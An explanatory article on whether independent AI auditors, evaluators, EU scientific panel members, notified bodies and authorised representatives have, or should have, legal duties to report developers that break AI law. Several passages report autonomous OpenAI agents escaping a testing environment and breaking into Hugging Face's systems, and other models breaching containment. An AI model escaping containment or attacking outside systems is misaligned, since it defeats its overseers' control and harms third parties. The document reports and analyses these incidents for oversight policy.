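# Duties of independent experts to report AI models that break the law

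## What a duty to report is, and who could bear it

A duty to report is a legal obligation to tell a named recipient, usually a public authority, about something one has learned, with a penalty for staying silent. Auditors of company accounts, bank employees and, in many places, teachers and doctors have such duties. The question of who could have one is newer in artificial intelligence. Developers, the companies that train AI models and are legally responsible for them, increasingly let outsiders test, audit and advise on their work. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that these outsiders might find a developer breaking.

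Take an outside expert, meaning anyone who examines a model or a developer's practices without being an employee. She spends two weeks testing a new model under a contract with a confidentiality clause. Among the files she receives is a record showing that the developer never ran a safety test that the law required before release. The regulator has no idea. What she can do next depends on where the law and her contract have put her, and there are four possibilities:

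- Forbidden to tell: her contract bars her from disclosing anything she saw, with no exception for regulators, and the developer can sue if she speaks.
- Free to tell: she worked out the breach from public documents and the public product, and no agreement stops her from talking about it.
- Protected when telling: a statute bars the developer from suing her or ending her contract because she went to the regulator.
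- Obliged to tell: a statute gives her ten days to notify the regulator and fines her if she does not.

If a statute requires an expert to report but leaves her confidentiality clause in force, she has to break one or the other. If the law protects her when she reports but doesn't require her to, she can stay silent without having to explain why. An intermediate arrangement, a power to alert, lets its holder trigger an official response but doesn't oblige her to. Members of the EU's scientific panel on AI have this power.

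### Six terms

Reporting duties that sound alike can differ in who must report, what triggers the duty, who receives the report, how soon the report is due, what happens to someone who fails to report, and what protection the reporter gets.

The trigger is probably the hardest of these to set. A law can require a report when the expert knows of a breach, when she has facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe in one, or when she merely suspects it. In the example she has a record of the missing test, so she knows. If she had instead found a gap in a log where the test should have been, she would have a suspicion, and two evasive answers from staff might turn it into a reasonable belief. Findings about a model's behaviour are less clear than findings about paperwork. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains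 "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, so an expert who must know of a breach before reporting it might wait a long time.

For example, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed federal rules in its *Advanced AI Framework*. One would require developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control that injures someone.

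| Term | What Anthropic proposes for developers |
|---|---|
| Bearer | A developer whose models take more than 10^25 computing operations to train, and which earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Trigger | Discovering an incident, or facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Recipient | A designated government agency |
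| Deadline | 15 days |
| Penalty | Civil penalties that rise with repeated violations and with global revenue |
| Protection | Exemption of the reported information from public-records laws; a ban on retaliation against people who report in good faith |

If the top row named an outside expert, much of the rest of the table would no longer fit. Fifteen days may be longer than her whole engagement, and a fine scaled to global revenue would have little effect on a small non-profit. The public-records exemption protects the developer's secrets, but her own worry is being sued or losing the next contract. A ban on retaliation would help her only if it covered outsiders and prohibited both. She would also have to choose whom to tell. She could go to the developer first and then, if nothing happens, to its board and finally the regulator, which is known as escalation. Or she could go straight to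 the regulator, which would deny the developer the chance to correct her mistakes but also keep it from hiding the problem before the regulator looks.

### The outside experts

An auditor checks whether a developer complies with a law or with its own published rules. The developer usually hires and pays the auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors need secure access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. They judged that auditing in this full sense did not exist in the AI industry as of December 2025.

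An evaluator tests a model or its safeguards for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. People confuse this job with auditing. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes evaluators as professionals who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. The distinction matters for a duty to report because an evaluator may never check whether the developer is obeying the law. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Most evaluators see only what an ordinary user sees. Those with more access work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

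Outside investigators may get little access even after a serious incident. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Its three researchers were limited to six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Under a broader arrangement, called embedded assessment, evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic has begun to use it voluntarily, and its chief executive wants legislation to include it (Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

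Members of a government-appointed panel have no obligations to the developer, and any fee they receive comes from public money. They see what the authority can obtain from developers and chooses to share, along with what they learn from their own research. Independent researchers have a university salary, a grant or no funding, and they generally work with the publicly available product. They also face the most risk. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on earlier studies to describe researchers who risk losing access or facing legal threats for probing a model.

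An expert's access to a model limits what she can report. Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer that sometimes answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and tried to catch the substitutions with varying amounts of data, computing power and access to the models' internal layers. Access was decisive for this task, though data and computing power mattered more for estimating how unequally a model treats two groups. Small classifiers are very different from the largest models, so the result is suggestive at best. Still, an expert who sees only a model's outputs may be unable to spot faked evidence, which is surely among the breaches a regulator would most want to hear about.

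Breaches of procedure are even harder to see from outside. Nobody can learn from a public chatbot that its developer skipped an internal review. But Brundage and colleagues found that existing assessments focus on technical systems, often just the models, and comparatively rarely examine organisational practices. A duty to report non-compliance would therefore apply to many people whose current work gives them little chance of finding any.

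### Dangerous findings and unlawful ones

Non-compliance means breaking a legal requirement. A breach can be as minor as publishing a document a week late, and many alarming findings involve no breach.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that a dangerous incident can fall outside a reporting rule. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents, which the statute defines narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues write that the break-in did not trigger this duty. The break-in may well have broken other laws, but an expert with a duty to report violations of SB 53's incident rule would have had nothing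 to report, since OpenAI had not violated it by keeping quiet. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says the EU's rule also has important limits, and uses the same case to argue for interpreting the EU AI Act in light of its purpose. It cites the RubyGems incident of May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal that June as further signs of the risk of underreporting.

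The line is even less clear because several AI laws rest on documents that developers write themselves. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 leaves developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. A developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so what it writes there is legally binding on that developer but not on others.

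Suppose one developer promises an outside biosecurity test before every release, and a rival promises only "appropriate testing". An evaluator learns that both skipped the outside test. The first developer has broken the law, but the rival may not have, although the danger is the same. The evaluator must interpret a corporate document to know whether she has found non-compliance, and evaluators don't train for that. Developers can also revise their frameworks, so the document she has to interpret may change.

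A duty to report breaches might make this worse by giving developers another reason to promise little. Requiring minimum contents helps, and Anthropic proposes that every framework describe the standards, evaluations and mitigations that the developer applies to each major risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be as it implements SB 53. Whoever drafts a duty for outside experts must also choose what triggers it. A duty triggered by non-compliance would miss cases like the Hugging Face break-in, while one triggered by danger would require experts to decide which lawful findings are bad enough to report, and to risk a fine if they get it wrong.

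### Where AI law puts the duty now

So far AI law mostly puts reporting duties on developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These are all tasks for the developer, though Illinois also provides for outside audits. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 25 June 2026 would make frontier developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Six US companies signed an accord of voluntary commitments at the White House that September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

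The EU AI Act likewise requires developers to report serious incidents. It also places some narrow duties on two groups of outsiders, the bodies that certify certain high-risk systems and the representatives that foreign developers appoint in the EU. The main rules on high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

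Proposals that give outside experts a large role also tend not to give them a duty to report. Under Anthropic's framework, an independent evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and could air concerns about the developer's conduct, subject to confidentiality. The government agency could act on the review, but the evaluator would not have to notify the agency of a breach. California is still working out who counts as qualified. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, Johnson reported.

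### The case for a duty and the case against

Both sides make predictions about how developers and experts would behave. There is little evidence from AI so far, but finance, child protection and aviation have had reporting duties for decades, and their experience can count for or against each prediction.

The case for a duty to report begins with developers' control over information about their models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. Amodei, whose company publishes model cards and risk reports that run to hundreds of pages, conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball, in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), took this as an admission that a long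 report is not necessarily complete. Regulators are poorly placed to fill the gaps. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to provide. An outside expert may therefore be the only person who understands a breach and does not work for the company that committed it.

The evaluator also has reasons to keep quiet. If reporting is her choice, the developer can punish her for it by hiring someone else next time, and she knows this from the start. Anthropic itself warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out whoever will ask least of them. If every evaluator had a duty to report, developers would gain no advantage by hiring a discreet one, and she could truthfully say she had no choice. This works only if developers cannot do without evaluators and the penalty for silence outweighs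 the value of the next contract. Even then, a developer could look for evaluators who are likely to find fewer problems.

A milder remedy is to make reporting safe but optional. Bommasani and colleagues recommend whistleblower protections and safe harbours for outside evaluators. A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow stated conditions will not face lawsuits or punishment. These measures work well for experts who stay silent because they fear a lawsuit, but less well for those who hope to be hired again. A developer can decline to renew a contract without giving a reason, and retaliation of that kind is hard to prove.

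Opponents of a duty to report expect developers to respond by refusing evaluators access. Firms already resist giving auditors access, citing trade secrets and privacy, and as of late 2025 taking part in outside assessment was voluntary. An evaluator who must report what she finds is a greater risk to a developer than one who can choose whether to report. If evaluation were mandatory, a developer could no longer refuse everyone, but it could still offer less time, fewer files and more guarded conversations with staff.

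Experts would adapt too, in ways that depend heavily on what triggers the duty. If only knowledge triggers it, they can protect themselves by not learning of breaches, for example by not looking into a strange log entry and by keeping the scope of their work narrow. If suspicion is enough, they are safest reporting everything, and a regulator with too few technical staff would have to find the real breaches among the reports. A reasonable-belief standard sits between the two and could cause some of both problems.

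Independent researchers would have the least reason to continue their work under a duty to report. They have no contract to lose, but nobody pays them to take on legal risk, and a fine for failing to report would add to the threats some already face for examining models. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for good-faith research that follows established best practices. A duty to report could include a similar safe harbour, but lawmakers would then have to specify which practices unpaid researchers must follow, and somebody would have to cover the cost of following them.

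## The EU scientific panel: experts who may raise an alert

Article 68 of the EU AI Act created a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. If a majority of the panel's members agree that there is reason to suspect a serious risk from a model, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", though no rule obliges them to. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do about the alert.

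### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission announced the appointment of 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a PhD or equivalent experience and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as testing what models can do or measuring the computing power behind them. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Most work in academia, according to the Commission's page about the panel. One of the American members is Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

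While they serve, members may not work for or have a contract with a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Each member also publishes a declaration of interests covering the past five years of jobs, consulting, advisory board roles and research funding, including funding for the member's employer. A member whose institute takes a developer's money must therefore disclose it, but the rules don't seem to exclude her automatically.

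The panel is less independent of the Commission. The Commission chooses the members and runs the panel's secretariat through the AI Office and the Commission's own research centre. Members may not take instructions from anyone, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) points out, but the Commission receives their alerts and also decides whether to renew their two-year terms.

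The Commission pays members only for leading (as "rapporteur") or contributing to tasks that the AI Office has requested. Other members get travel expenses. A member who prepares an alert on her own initiative is apparently not paid for that work.

Members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss a member who reveals confidential information learned through the panel. The EU treaties also bind members to professional secrecy, even after their terms end.

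### The two grounds for an alert

The wording on the European Commission's *Article 90* page is that the panel "may provide a qualified alert" where it has "reason to suspect" one of two things:

- a general-purpose model poses a concrete identifiable risk at Union level; or
- a general-purpose model meets the conditions of Article 51, which defines models with systemic risk.

Suppose a panel member tests a public model in her own lab and finds that it reliably writes working attacks on control software used by power grids across Europe. She has reason to suspect a concrete risk and doesn't have to show that anyone has attacked a grid. A general worry that models are getting better at hacking probably wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't identify a specific risk from a specific model. "Reason to suspect" is a lower standard than knowledge or reasonable belief, but a hunch alone would not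 meet it.

The second ground for an alert is that a model appears to belong in the class of models with systemic risk. Developers of these models have extra obligations, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. A model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does once its training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The Commission can also designate a model by decision, considering its size, training data and number of users. If a panel member estimated from public evidence that a developer had trained an unlisted model past the threshold, she could propose an alert.

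Neither ground is non-compliance itself. If the same member learned that a developer had skipped part of its compulsory risk assessment, the breach alone would not justify an alert. She would have to argue that the model itself poses a concrete risk, which is hard without the assessment that would have revealed it. The panel can also send an alert about a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule. The second ground comes closest to a breach, since Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold. An alert might expose a developer that had failed to notify, but the panel would not need to accuse it of a breach.

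Companies that build products on someone else's model can formally complain that the model's developer has infringed Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, using the procedure in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). This gives them a more direct way to report a breach than the panel has, because the panel's alerts must be about risk or classification.

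### How the panel adopts an alert

An alert has to name the developer's point of contact, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It can include anything else the panel thinks relevant, such as information it gathered itself. The Commission's 2025 regulation sets out how one comes about:

1. Members may decide at any time to prepare an alert. They don't need the AI Office to ask.
2. They gather evidence. If three members want a hearing with outside stakeholders, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. To get documents from a developer, a rapporteur needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and must then persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office has two weeks to answer.
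3. The panel votes. An alert needs at least a simple majority of the members, which with a full panel means 31 of 60.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can also correct or withdraw it.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to evaluate the alert and either launch a measure or close it.

The two weeks in the last step start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can delay the start by asking for more information. The panel has no deadline, so a member could find the grid attacks in March and still be waiting for a vote in June without anyone breaking a rule.

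The document rules also make voting difficult, because only the rapporteur and the contributors, typically three people in all, may see what the Commission obtains from a developer at the panel's request. The other 57 members would have to base their votes on what those three could tell them. Members who doubt the evidence and can't check it might reasonably vote no.

According to the regulation's preamble, an alert requires a majority because of its possible implications for the developer. How hard that majority is to reach will depend partly on the panel's rules of procedure, which must cover voting by silence. In a silence procedure, a proposal passes unless enough members object by a deadline. If the panel used this procedure for alerts, members who did not respond would help an alert pass, whereas in an ordinary vote they would count against it.

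### What the Commission may do with it

An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers but doesn't oblige it to. The Commission must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then request documents and information under Article 91 or evaluate the model under Article 92. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the measures the Commission may request from the developer: complying with the Act, reducing a risk, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission may request risk reduction only after it has evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, so an alert alone is not enough. Article 94 gives developers procedural rights during this process.

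The panel may send an alert, and the Commission may investigate and request measures, but neither is required to. The firm obligations are on the AI Office, which must evaluate each alert and decide whether to act. If the office closes an alert, the regulation doesn't require it to tell the panel why, although it must give reasons for refusing a document request.

The Commission can use the same powers without an alert, but an alert sets a deadline. The AI Office could leave an expert's email unanswered, whereas it has to make a decision about an alert within two weeks. It is unclear how much it could do in that time. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

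### Testing a model on the Commission's behalf

Panel members can also look for non-compliance as evaluators for the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the documents the developer supplied aren't sufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert on the first ground. The Commission may appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation.

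| | Alert (Article 90) | Evaluation (Article 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The panel | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board |
| Subject | A concrete risk, or the model's classification | Compliance with the Act, or systemic risk |
| Who does the work | Panel members | The AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints |
| Access | What members already have, plus any documents the Commission obtains for them | Whatever access to the model the Commission requests |
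| Result | A reasoned alert that a majority supports | Findings for the Commission |

Unlike an evaluator hired by the developer, an appointed expert who finds a breach has no difficult choice about whether to tell the regulator, because the regulator is her client. But she can examine only the models the Commission chooses, so she is little help in finding breaches that the Commission has no reason to suspect.

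The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets the procedural rules for these evaluations. It allows the Commission to demand deep access, including to the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which would make it harder for the developer to tailor answers to their queries. Both powers go far beyond what most evaluators get by agreement.

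The Commission normally has to choose evaluators through an open call, but it can appoint panel members as evaluators directly. It must consider their ties to developers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object that an expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria, and the Commission can end her appointment if the developer proves this "manifestly and unequivocally". It can also remove her if new ties put her independence in serious doubt, or if she fails to protect confidential information.

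The Commission may order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings, but only on a preliminary finding that the developer has infringed the Act. An alert about a dangerous but lawful model would not be enough. A developer facing a fine can see much of the Commission's file, but not the panel's internal documents and correspondence, which should make it harder to find out which member first proposed an alert. The Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

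The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the draft's access powers but wanted stricter rules for the experts. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) compared the draft with the practice of two EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare five years of interests. The draft did not require a declaration of interests, but the final rules do, and they include the power to end appointments, which Uuk also asked for.

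Uuk's other main request about experts was to ban them from joining a developer for 12 months after an evaluation, to discourage them from writing favourable assessments to get hired. The Commission didn't adopt it. But Uuk wanted to let people move straight from developers into evaluation until August 2028, because so few others are qualified.

The final rules do not require the Commission to publish even a summary of what its evaluators find. If an expert reports a serious breach and the Commission does nothing, confidentiality would generally prevent her from revealing what she found.

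### No known alert so far

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the panel had issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, describes the panel's work in some detail and mentions none. This isn't conclusive, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to confidentiality, but doesn't list alerts in that requirement.

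The panel had grounds for an alert after the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents in which models escaped their developers' control. It held a special meeting on 9 October, and members then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies to list every instance of a model breaching containment, and to say whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed since. The experts were able to influence an investigation without a vote or a formal alert because the AI Office was already interested. An alert would matter more if the AI Office weren't interested.

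It is also unclear how far the Act covers such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether it applies to models that escape a testing environment. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). If the exemption covers these models, it would also limit what an alert could achieve, since an alert only allows the Commission to use powers that the Act already gives it.

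Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders that called for the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. The panel's power to issue alerts doesn't provide that capacity, because its members have no right to inspect a developer.

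### A shared power compared with an individual duty

If the Act instead required each of the 60 members to report any suspected concrete risk within ten days, and fined those who didn't, the AI Office would hear about the grid attacks sooner. But a duty to report on suspicion alone would encourage over-reporting, and the AI Office has only a few dozen staff to sort through the reports. The majority vote filters out weak cases before they reach the office.

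Discretion also lets the Act allow alerts about dangers as well as breaches, because panel members don't risk a fine if they misjudge which lawful findings are dangerous enough to report. Since the panel votes on alerts, a developer that resents one has to blame the whole panel, which matters to a researcher who may later need that developer's cooperation. Fewer experts might have applied if membership had come with personal liability.

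A drawback is that no particular member is responsible if the panel fails to raise an alert. Each member can assume that someone else will prepare it, and whoever does the work must use their own time. The regulation doesn't require the panel to record why it voted against an alert or never held a vote. The power to raise alerts is also poorly suited to urgent cases. The panel didn't meet in person until 23 November, almost six months after its appointment, although the October meeting suggests that it can hold a special meeting when something happens.

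Suppose the panel votes on the grid attacks, and 25 members are for an alert and 35 against. The 25 cannot send a minority alert, but they can try again, and the regulation does not limit how often. If the panel has a rapporteur for the task, they also have enough members to back a request for the developer's documents, which takes 20. Better evidence might win them the six more votes they need. They could also seek a public hearing, although that would warn the developer.

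A member who is alone in her view has fewer options. The simplest is to talk to the AI Office, whose staff she already deals with through the secretariat. Members could propose topics for future work at the November meeting, and the AI Office can investigate on its own initiative if she convinces it. But whether to act is then entirely up to the AI Office, and the two-week deadline doesn't apply.

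She could also complain as a private citizen. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a tool that lets anyone report alleged infringements to the AI Office. The tool covers AI systems for which the Office alone is responsible for enforcement, so a breach that concerns only the underlying model may not qualify. Whether the EU Whistleblower Directive would protect her is a separate question.

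Panel members can make some findings public. The member who discovered the grid attacks found them in her own lab, on a public model, so the panel's confidentiality rules shouldn't stop her from publishing that work. But she couldn't publish confidential documents she had seen as a rapporteur, even if they contained the proof. Resigning wouldn't release her, because the duty of professional secrecy continues after she leaves.

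## Assessors and representatives in the EU AI Act: the duties that already exist

Members of the EU's scientific panel don't work for developers and can choose whether to raise an alert. The AI Act and its code of practice also involve three groups of outsiders whom developers pay. Notified bodies certify some high-risk AI systems, authorised representatives act for developers based outside the EU, and independent external evaluators test the most capable models. Notified bodies and representatives must tell an authority about certain problems. Evaluators are the most likely to discover that a model breaks the law, but neither the Act nor the code requires them to report it.

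### Notified bodies

A notified body is a company or institute that a national authority has licensed to check products against EU law. Under the AI Act, notified bodies assess systems, which are finished products such as software that matches faces to a watchlist. They don't certify general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. *AI Audits*, a 2025 memo comparing EU and US rules, points out that the Act explicitly requires third-party audits only for high-risk systems. Articles 53 and 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model developers, don't require any.

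Most high-risk systems don't need a notified body either. The Act counts a system as high-risk if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring or border control, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Of the systems used for sensitive purposes, only biometric ones currently involve notified bodies, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The developer of a hiring tool, for example, assesses it in-house. For regulated products, whether the developer needs an outside assessor depends on the law covering that product.

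Developers of biometric systems can also assess their own systems if they have applied official technical standards that cover all the requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one of these standards, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development. As more are published, more biometrics developers will be able to do without a notified body, and fewer outsiders will be in a position to report anything.

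Where a notified body is involved, it periodically audits the developer's quality management, can examine the training and test data, and can get access to the trained model itself if there is no other way to determine whether the system meets the requirements. Article 44, in the copy of the *EU AI Act* (2024) held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, applies when a certified system stops meeting the requirements. The notified body must then restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. It must give reasons, and the developer can appeal.

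Article 45 requires a notified body to inform the notifying authority, which licenses and monitors assessors, of "any refusal, restriction, suspension or withdrawal" of a certificate (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 45*).

Suppose a notified body audits a face-recognition system used at football stadiums and finds that the developer retrained it without checking whether it now misidentifies some groups more often than others. The notified body gives the developer three months to run the checks and correct any errors. If the developer does so, the certificate stands, and Article 45 doesn't require the notified body to tell anyone that the system was in breach. If the developer misses the deadline and the notified body suspends the certificate, the notified body must report the suspension.

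A notified body's duty to report therefore depends on its own decision about a certificate, not on the breach itself. Nobody has to decide how much suspicion is enough to require a report, since everyone can tell whether a certificate has been suspended. The developer also gets a chance to correct the breach first, but this means the authority may never hear about breaches that developers correct in time, including repeated ones.

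Article 45 sets no deadline for the report. The authority that receives it supervises assessors, while a market surveillance authority enforces the rules against developers. In countries where these are separate agencies, the report still has to reach the second one. The Act's list of fines for notified bodies doesn't include Article 45, but a notified body that neglects its obligations can lose its licence, which is probably a bigger worry than a fine.

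Notified bodies must also share information about negative results with other bodies that assess the same types of system, according to the paragraph of the Act reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a compliance website. This will make it harder for a developer that fails one assessment to seek a pass from another body. No comparable rule applies to evaluators of general-purpose models.

Articles 44 and 45 have applied since 2 August 2026, because the 2026 amendments postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. Notified bodies therefore already have a duty to report, but they have almost nothing to report yet because the requirements that a certificate is supposed to confirm are in the postponed sections. Those requirements will apply to biometric systems from December 2027 and to regulated products from August 2028.

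The amendments also created a case in which a notified body works for the regulator. If a developer builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, and the system needs outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, though the developer pays it directly. An assessor who told the Commission about a breach would therefore be reporting to her own client. Her assessment would cover only the biometric system, not the model's other capabilities.

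### Authorised representatives

A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54* page lists the tasks in the representative's written mandate. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation and met its obligations under Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, Article 55. It also keeps the documentation available to the authorities for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests.

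The representative must resign if it "considers or has reason to consider" that the developer is breaching its obligations under the Act. It must also immediately tell the AI Office that it has resigned and why.

The representative's duty is the closest thing in the Act to a whistleblowing duty about a model. It requires an outsider to go to the regulator when they have "reason to consider" that a developer has broken the rules, even without proof. The scientific panel's alerts, by contrast, are optional and require grounds beyond a breach. The representative's duty already applies, since the chapter on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

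For example, the representative of a Californian developer reads the documentation for a new model and finds no results for a cybersecurity evaluation that the developer was legally required to run. The representative asks about them twice and gets evasive answers both times. By then it surely has reason to consider the developer in breach, so it must end its mandate and write to the AI Office.

A notified body can set a deadline for corrections, but Article 54 doesn't let the representative do so. Read literally, the article ends the relationship over a document that is a week late just as it does over a missing safety evaluation. A representative would probably ask the developer to correct a small breach and wait, but the article doesn't specify how long it may wait.

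The representative also loses its income from that client by reporting. A business that represents a dozen developers might worry that reporting one would drive away the others, and could avoid having to report by not reading the documentation too closely. It isn't clear what would happen to a representative that kept quiet. The 2026 amendments require member states to set penalties for any infringement by an "operator", a term that includes representatives. But only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and its specific power under the Act to impose fines for breaking those rules covers developers. Article 54 doesn't mention protection from lawsuits, although a legal duty to report would presumably be a good defence.

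The Act defines a representative as someone who has accepted a mandate to carry out the developer's obligations "on its behalf", so a representative is not an independent expert. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, traces the role to earlier EU laws on data protection, online platforms and medical devices, where it gives people in Europe an accessible point of contact with a foreign company. The definition does not require technical skill. It also allows a developer to appoint its own European subsidiary, which seems unlikely to resign in order to report its parent.

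Even a diligent representative works mostly from what the developer has written. It may notice that an evaluation is missing, but if the developer has invented a result, the documentation will look complete. An evaluator who had worked with the developer's staff might know that the result was invented. If she told the representative, it would have reason to consider the developer in breach and would have to report. But her confidentiality clause might well forbid her to tell the representative, and the Act gives her no right to do so despite the clause.

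The duty also doesn't cover every model. Developers based in the EU, such as France's Mistral, don't need a representative, so nobody has this duty for their models. Article 54 also exempts developers of open-source models unless the model has systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A parallel provision, on the European Commission's *Article 22* page, requires foreign developers of high-risk systems to appoint representatives. Those representatives will have to resign and report on similar terms, but they will report to a market surveillance authority, and the duty won't apply before December 2027.

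### External evaluators under the code of practice

Developers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. According to *AI Audits*, its signatories by September 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers models with systemic risk, and its Appendix 3.5 commits developers to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

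There are two exceptions, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises:

- The developer can show that the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe enough. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that this depends on similar benchmark scores and similar features, such as architecture. Developers rarely know enough about a rival's model to make the comparison, so the exception mostly helps those releasing a variant of their own.
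- The developer has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed.

Evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. The developer must give them adequate access, which representatives do not get. This access can include the model's internal activity, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards.

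External evaluators' findings reach the AI Office in a document that the developer writes. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer sends the AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to go ahead. It must include the results of all evaluations relevant to understanding those risks, along with any available reports by the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators decide whether to publish their own work.

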